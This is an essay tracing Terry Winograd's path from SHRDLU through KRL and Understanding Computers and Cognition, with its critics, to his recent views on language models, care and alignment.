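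John Haugeland, another philosopher, went further in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, which the blog The Universe of Discourse (2026) quotes. He thought the micro-world itself was SHRDLU's fundamental limitation, because it had been "stripped of anything that could ever require genuine wit or understanding". This is too harsh if it means that SHRDLU's task was trivial. The program had to work out what "it" and "one" meant from the preceding conversation, and it could build a steeple from a definition it had just learned. But the Coke bottle example supports Haugeland's main point, since the blocks world contains nothing like furniture polish.

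The laboratory was right that some of its methods could be used elsewhere. Outside groups connected SHRDLU to other programs, and LUNAR showed that a comparable design could answer questions about real scientific data. In both cases, however, researchers moved from one narrow domain to another. They did not join two domains into a broader one, which Dreyfus said could not work.

It is less clear that Dreyfus had shown that extending SHRDLU beyond its blocks was impossible. SHRDLU's failure to grow also fits a simpler explanation, that everyday knowledge is enormous and one student could write down only a tiny part of it. In 1973 Winograd thought it was folly "at this point" to try to give a program everything that a person knows, which left open the possibility of doing it later. If the problem was only size, the program should have gradually improved as researchers added facts, but if Dreyfus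 was right, each new fact would have depended on other knowledge that nobody had written down. Nobody had extended SHRDLU far enough to find out which explanation was right.

### Was the optimism unreasonable?

Stuart Armstrong's *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, disputes the idea that SHRDLU's admirers should have known better. Armstrong quotes the start of the dialogue and observes that it is hard not to see intelligence in replies such as "I don't understand which pyramid you mean". People are used to hearing language from other people, so outsiders would assume that the program was more complex than it was.

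The researchers knew exactly how complex SHRDLU was, so Armstrong thinks they made a different mistake. They took its dialogue as a sign that understanding was simpler than people had supposed. He considers this wrong but not unreasonable at the time. He argues that if symbolic AI had succeeded, people would now describe SHRDLU as an early example of a program that understood.

One reader objected to the idea that SHRDLU did not understand, arguing that it had an accurate model of its world and that this was what understanding meant, although the model was simple and could not be scaled up. Another thought Armstrong's phrase "completely incorrect" referred to SHRDLU itself, and objected that modern automated planning, which works out sequences of actions, derives from the research behind SHRDLU and Micro-Planner. Armstrong answered that the phrase referred only to the hope that symbol manipulation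 would soon produce a full artificial intelligence.

A third reader questioned whether the people involved had been so confident, and suggested that Winograd had seen the limits of his approach and considered it a dead end. Armstrong replied that Winograd seemed to have changed his mind only some years later, after encountering Dreyfus's arguments. Both are partly right. The 1974 lectures show that Winograd already saw serious faults in SHRDLU, but he expected to correct them with a better symbolic system and spent the next few years trying to build one.

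### From KRL to "What Does It Mean to Understand Language?"

Winograd moved to Stanford in 1973, at first as a visiting assistant professor, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). A few months later, in his fourth Tokyo lecture, he sketched a new way to represent knowledge that would combine features of the existing ones. He developed these ideas with Daniel Bobrow, who had written STUDENT and now worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The result was Knowledge Representation Language (KRL), which they described in *An Overview of KRL* (1977).

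KRL grouped a program's information about a thing in one place, along with procedures for using it. A program could describe the same thing in several ways, such as treating one trip as both a journey and a visit to a friend. To interpret something new, a program would compare it with a typical example and record the differences. Bobrow and Winograd hoped this would let programs work with partial knowledge and inexact matches, which brittle programs handled badly.

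The first version, KRL-0, did not go well. In *Experience with KRL-0* (1977), Bobrow, Winograd and their colleagues wrote more about their difficulties and disappointments than about their successes, because they had learned mostly from problems. They planned an improved version, KRL-1, but it never became a foundation for the broad language-understanding systems they had in mind.

KRL also had a problem that better programming would not have solved. Bobrow and Winograd deliberately designed it as a set of tools, without deciding what a program should know about any subject. A programmer could use KRL to record that people put polish on tables, but would still have to anticipate that this fact might determine what "it" refers to in a sentence.

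While this work was going on, in the mid-1970s, Winograd and Bobrow took part in informal discussions at Berkeley with two critics of AI, Dreyfus and the philosopher of language John Searle. In 1976 Fernando Flores came to Stanford. He had been a minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile and had spent three years in prison after the 1973 military coup. Flores introduced Winograd to philosophical work on interpretation and to the idea that people use language to make commitments to one another.

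Winograd's view of meaning was complex from the start. In Tokyo he had said that people cannot define words such as "chair" and "stool" exactly, and that a concept's meaning depends on its connections with all other concepts. At the time he took this as a reason to use procedures, which could simulate how people use concepts even if nobody could define them. He described every use of language as a way of activating procedures in the hearer, as if a sentence were a program for the hearer to run.

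Winograd gave up this view in "What Does It Mean to Understand Language?", published in *Cognitive Science* in 1980. He had first tried to write the paper as a systematic argument, but found the result unconvincing and instead described how his thinking had changed since SHRDLU. He now thought that research on language had concentrated too much on what happens inside one person's head, and that it also had to study what people do with language when dealing with one another. A request, for example, is a speech act, something a person does by speaking, and an answer to it may commit the person who gives it. People interpret both by relying on a shared background that they mostly leave unstated.

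Winograd later gave a more practical account of the same change, quoted in a reply to Armstrong's post. He said he had realised that communication depends on "the real intelligence on the part of the listener", and that since a computer lacked this intelligence, other ways of communicating with it could be more effective than English. The remark fits his later career in human-computer interaction, but it is a recollection and leaves out much of the philosophy in the 1980 paper. He also changed his plan to publish a series of books on how computers could understand language, and only the first volume, on syntax, appeared.

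## The argument of Understanding Computers and Cognition, and the replies

Flores had directed the state-owned corporations in Allende's government and helped to apply cybernetics, the theory of control and communication, to practical management. His conversations with Winograd at Stanford grew into a paper and then, over several drafts, into the book *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). Winograd and Flores wrote in the preface that they wanted to "dissolve" questions such as "Can computers think?" because such questions depend on a view of thought and language that they rejected.

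The book makes a narrow claim and a broad one. The narrow claim, which Winograd and Flores call their central claim, is that current theories of computers rest on a "misinterpretation of the nature of human cognition and language" (reprinted in the 2017 blog post *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?*). Computers designed on this basis can treat knowledge only as a collection of facts, and communication only as the transfer of information. This claim is about how people were designing computers in the 1980s. Elsewhere in the book, Winograd and Flores make the broad claim, concluding that computers cannot understand language at all and that nobody can build a machine that behaves intelligently.

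### From rules to background

Winograd and Flores argued against what they called the rationalistic tradition, the view that thought is the application of rules to representations of objects and their properties. Winograd traced its history in "Thinking Machines: Can There Be? Are We?", a 1987 talk reprinted in Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995). In the seventeenth century, Hobbes described reasoning as a kind of addition, and Leibniz hoped that philosophers would settle disputes by calculating. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, turned this idea into the hypothesis that a physical system for manipulating symbols has everything it needs for general intelligent action.

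The German philosopher Martin Heidegger started from practical activity instead. A carpenter hammering does not usually think of the hammer as an object with a certain weight and length. The carpenter notices the hammer when it slips, breaks or goes missing, an interruption that Winograd and Flores call a breakdown. The carpenter then considers its properties, and which ones matter depends on what went wrong. On this view, a description in terms of objects and properties comes after skilled activity and cannot be its foundation.

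Heidegger's student Hans-Georg Gadamer made the related point that people can make sense of a remark only because they already have expectations, which he called prejudices. Winograd and Flores adopt this view and add that "our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit".

The book illustrates this with a conversation. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first looks, cannot find it and asks where it is. The second replies that it's in the cells of the eggplant, which is true but useless to someone who is thirsty. A stricter definition of "water", such as enough liquid to pour, would fix this case but mislead someone who wanted to know why the food was getting damp, so a good answer depends on why the person is asking.

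In his 1987 talk, Winograd gave the example of a doctor asking a nurse, "Is the patient eating?" The doctor may want to know what the patient is doing at that moment. If the patient has anorexia, the question may be about the past day, and after surgery it may be about whether the patient has taken any nutrition by mouth. The nurse usually answers the right question without noticing that there was a choice. A programmer can give each meaning its own symbol and write rules for choosing among them, but those rules contain terms that also need interpreting.

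Winograd and Flores took a biological argument from Humberto Maturana, a Chilean scientist who had studied the frog's eye. Some fibres in the frog's optic nerve respond to small, dark, moving spots. A fly and a moving dot produce the same response, and the frog can catch a fly without having a concept of one. Its nervous system works well in a pond because of how its species evolved and how the animal has interacted with its surroundings. Maturana concluded that any representation of a fly is part of an observer's description of the frog.

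The last part of the argument concerns speech acts. The British philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that saying "You're hired" gives someone a job rather than describing one. John Searle extended this idea to everyday requests and promises. Someone who promises a report by Friday takes on an obligation, and the other person can fairly complain if it doesn't arrive. Statements can also commit the speaker, since someone who says there is water in the refrigerator is vouching for it. Winograd and Flores argue that computers can pass on the commitments of the people who program and use them but cannot make commitments of their own.

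### Blindness

Before a program can reason about anything, a programmer has to decide which objects, properties and relations it will represent. The program may combine them in ways the programmer did not foresee, but it cannot take account of anything the programmer left out. Winograd and Flores call this limitation blindness. People have blind spots too, because they also see things in particular terms. But a breakdown can lead people to find new terms, whereas a symbolic program gets them only when somebody rewrites it.

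The book treats SHRDLU as a program of this kind. Winograd had decided in advance that SHRDLU's world contained blocks, pyramids and a box, with sizes, colours and positions. The program could learn what a steeple was, because a steeple is a combination of these things, but not that a block was chipped or that the user was bored. When it printed "OK", it had not agreed to anything as a builder would, and nobody could have held it responsible for a badly built stack.

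Winograd thought the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied facts and if-then rules taken from human specialists, had the same weakness. The designer of a system for handling acid spills might not think of rain leaking into the building or a wrongly labelled bottle. More rules would cover more cases, but it was hard to predict how they would interact. After fifteen years of work, CADUCEUS, a medical diagnosis program, had about 6,500 rules relating symptoms. According to one report, it was right in only 75% of carefully selected test cases.

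He also compared these systems to bureaucracies, which work well in stable conditions where people can follow rules without much judgement. A clerk may say "I just follow the rules", just as the user of an expert system may say "That's what the knowledge base says". The person who wrote the rules could not foresee the case, and the person applying them did not write them, so neither takes responsibility for the result.

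### Conversations for action and the Coordinator

Winograd and Flores proposed that computers should help people coordinate. *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) gives the example of a nurse who phones a hospital pharmacy, asks which drugs are available and orders one. A designer who thinks in terms of information would study the drug database and the rules for choosing a drug, whereas Winograd would start with the order and what the nurse and pharmacist have to say to each other to complete it.

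His basic model was the conversation for action. It starts when one person asks another to do something, with some shared idea of what would count as doing it, which Winograd calls the conditions of satisfaction. The second person can promise to do it, decline, or make a counter-offer. After a promise, the second person does the work and reports that it is finished. The first person then either declares the result satisfactory, which completes the conversation, or says it isn't, which leaves the promise open. Either person can propose new conditions or back out at any point, so a conversation can end with the request unfulfilled.

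Some of these steps usually go unspoken. A manager does not ask employees each morning to come to work, but if one doesn't come, both the manager and the employee behave as though the manager had asked.

Flores and his colleagues built the model into The Coordinator, a message program that Action Technologies sold for personal computers. A user could select "Request" from a menu, type a message in ordinary English and add dates for a reply, for completion and for an alert. The recipient could then choose from a menu of responses such as "Promise", "Counter-offer" and "Decline", or promise to decide later. The program recorded these choices, so users could look up their outstanding promises and see who still owed them an answer.

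The Coordinator did not interpret the text of messages. Two people who often had lunch together could send a request that contained only the word "Noon?". Winograd had programmed SHRDLU to work out whether a sentence was a command and what it meant. With The Coordinator, users did both, and the program processed only the labels they had chosen.

The labels caused the best-known dispute about the system. Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto centre, argued in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993) that designing systems around speech act theory brings "an agenda of discipline and control" over the members of an organisation. A message such as "I'll see what I can do" illustrates her objection. It is often useful because it leaves open whether the speaker has promised anything, but The Coordinator encouraged people to settle that question and kept the answer on record.

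In *Categories, disciplines, and social coordination*, Winograd (1993) replied that people who know each other can clear up vague messages in person, but that large organisations spread over many places cannot rely on this and need some shared structure. He agreed with Suchman that no systematic account could capture the richness of social life, but said that he and Flores had never tried to provide one. He described their question as "How do you design to augment people's capacity to act?"

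That is a fair answer if Suchman's charge was that the model is a poor theory of conversation. It doesn't address her political objection, because the same record can help colleagues coordinate and help managers control them. The book's argument about blindness also applied to The Coordinator's list of speech acts, which was a fixed set of categories that its designers had chosen. Winograd had already accepted this in his 1987 article, which included a section on the blindnesses of his own approach. A later retrospective, *Two Decades of the Language-Action Perspective*, also found that the approach had "a slightly rationalistic bias".

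### The reviews

In 1987 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published several reviews of the book with a response from Winograd and Flores. Mark Stefik and Daniel Bobrow wrote one of the reviews, *T. Winograd and F. Flores, Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1987). Bobrow had designed KRL with Winograd, and the book rejected the approach behind that work. William Clancey, who built expert systems, was more sympathetic and subtitled his *Review of Winograd and Flores' understanding computers and cognition* (1986) "a favorable interpretation". He called the book "anti-illusion, not anti-technology", a description Winograd and Flores quoted with approval.

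In their response, Winograd and Flores pointed out that the reviewers had radically different ideas of what the book said. They took this as support for their theory that a text evokes an understanding that depends on the reader's background, rather than carrying information to the reader. This is a weak defence, since readers also disagree about what confused books say. Winograd and Flores added that a person's background consists largely of practices and concerns, so it can't be written down as a set of beliefs.

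John McCarthy, who had founded AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford, wrote a short, irritated note about the book, *Winograd's vagueness* (McCarthy, 1986). He said he would have defended the rationalistic orientation against the book's attack if Winograd himself had bothered to present some of it. But he particularly liked the refrigerator example, and he admitted that some of the book's cases were a problem for earlier formal methods. He thought solving them would take better logics for conclusions that a program may later withdraw, and perhaps a formal treatment of context. Another reviewer complained that the book caricatured AI's theories of meaning into a straw man.

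These objections concern only the book's account of symbolic AI. If McCarthy had formalised context, a symbolic program might have answered the refrigerator question sensibly, and even if he had failed, some other kind of machine might have done so.

Winograd himself raised a more serious problem for the broad claim in the 1987 talk. If a machine is any physical device that obeys the laws of nature, then the brain is a machine and intelligent machines already exist. Winograd therefore limited his scepticism to physical symbol systems. He considered connectionism, the attempt to produce intelligence from networks of simple units that learn, a brash and unproved hypothesis, but wrote that the problems of blindness and narrow domains "need not apply to a system that has developed through situated experience". Once he had accepted this, the argument from blindness counted only against building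 intelligent machines from hand-written representations, and could no longer show that such machines are impossible.

### The argument and language models

Language models are neural networks trained to predict large amounts of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. No programmer gives them a list of the objects and properties they can discuss. They do not quite fit the exception Winograd made in 1987 either, because learning from text is not the same as acting in a situation. But a language model can discuss refrigerators, debts and furniture polish in one conversation, and it can explain why the eggplant answer is no help to a thirsty person. Winograd could truthfully say in 1987 that nobody had built a machine that could "converse on everyday topics in ordinary language", but such machines now exist.

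The book may still be right that people cannot state their whole background. Their background affects what they write even when they don't mention it, and a network trained on enough text can learn many of the resulting patterns without anyone first putting the background into rules.

In an essay reprinted alongside Winograd's talk, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that a neural network would have to share people's needs, desires and emotions, and have a human-like body, before it could share their sense of which generalisations are appropriate. Language models learn from text and have no such body, yet they generalise well enough to hold conversations on almost any subject, so the Dreyfuses' argument has failed as a prediction about performance with language.

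Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011. He based it on Winograd's example of councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence or because "they" advocate it, where the verb determines which group "they" refers to. By about 2019, language models were correctly identifying what such pronouns referred to in roughly 90% of cases.

Researchers have also tested language models in the blocks world. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati gave OpenAI's o1-preview a standard set of block-stacking problems. It solved about 98% of them, but only about 53% when unrelated words replaced the names of the actions and relations. This change makes no difference to a conventional planning program, which uses names only as labels. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik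 Seipp reported that GPT-5 solved about as many planning-competition tasks as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. All the language models they tested still did worse when the names were disguised, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies. Companies have since released stronger models.

These tests measure how reliably a model can plan, but they provide little evidence about blindness because each problem comes with a complete list of objects and permitted actions. Open-ended conversation is better evidence against the book's predictions because nobody has decided beforehand what will be relevant.

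Neither kind of evidence settles whether a language model understands what it prints. Language models that can operate other software often pass the everyday test that Winograd proposed in 1974, since they carry out requests or try to. Winograd says they have no real understanding, so he evidently now requires more than passing that test.

Whether a computer can make a commitment is a separate question. A chatbot can print "I promise", but the responsibility falls on somebody else. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The decision is consistent with the book's view that a computer conveys other people's commitments. But it reflects how the law assigns responsibility today, and does not show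 that a machine could never make a commitment.

### Winograd on current AI

Winograd has continued to discuss these questions in retirement. He talked about the relationship between AI and human-computer interaction in a Stanford oral history, *Terry Winograd* (2023), and has since written and spoken increasingly about care. His December 2024 *Boston Review* essay, "Machines of Caring Grace", quotes Haugeland's remark that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn".

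In *What's up with AI*, slides for a talk at the Topos Institute, Winograd (2025) listed ten things that might distinguish people from computers, including consciousness, understanding and meaning. He then added an eleventh, care. He used the word in Heidegger's sense, for the way people find themselves involved with things that matter to them before they have formulated any values.

In the same talk he applied this idea to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want. He thought plans for reliable alignment rest on a naive assumption that people can articulate general "human values". He preferred an incremental approach, with guardrails against particular kinds of response. In 1986 he had argued that people cannot spell out everything they take for granted, and he now said much the same about their values.

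Winograd was blunter in the abstract for a February 2026 Stanford seminar, which Jellinek (2026) forwarded to a mailing list. He wrote that language models "have no real understanding or intention", although they often promote the illusion that they do. He gave no argument for this in the abstract. In the 1980s he could point to what programs failed to do, but no test score would show whether a model cares about anything.

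His practical advice does not depend on settling that question. He told The Almanac, a local newspaper, that AI is "tremendously useful in an operational sense", but people should not use it where human care is what matters. He also said economic and business decisions, not the technology, will determine whether AI improves people's jobs or replaces them.
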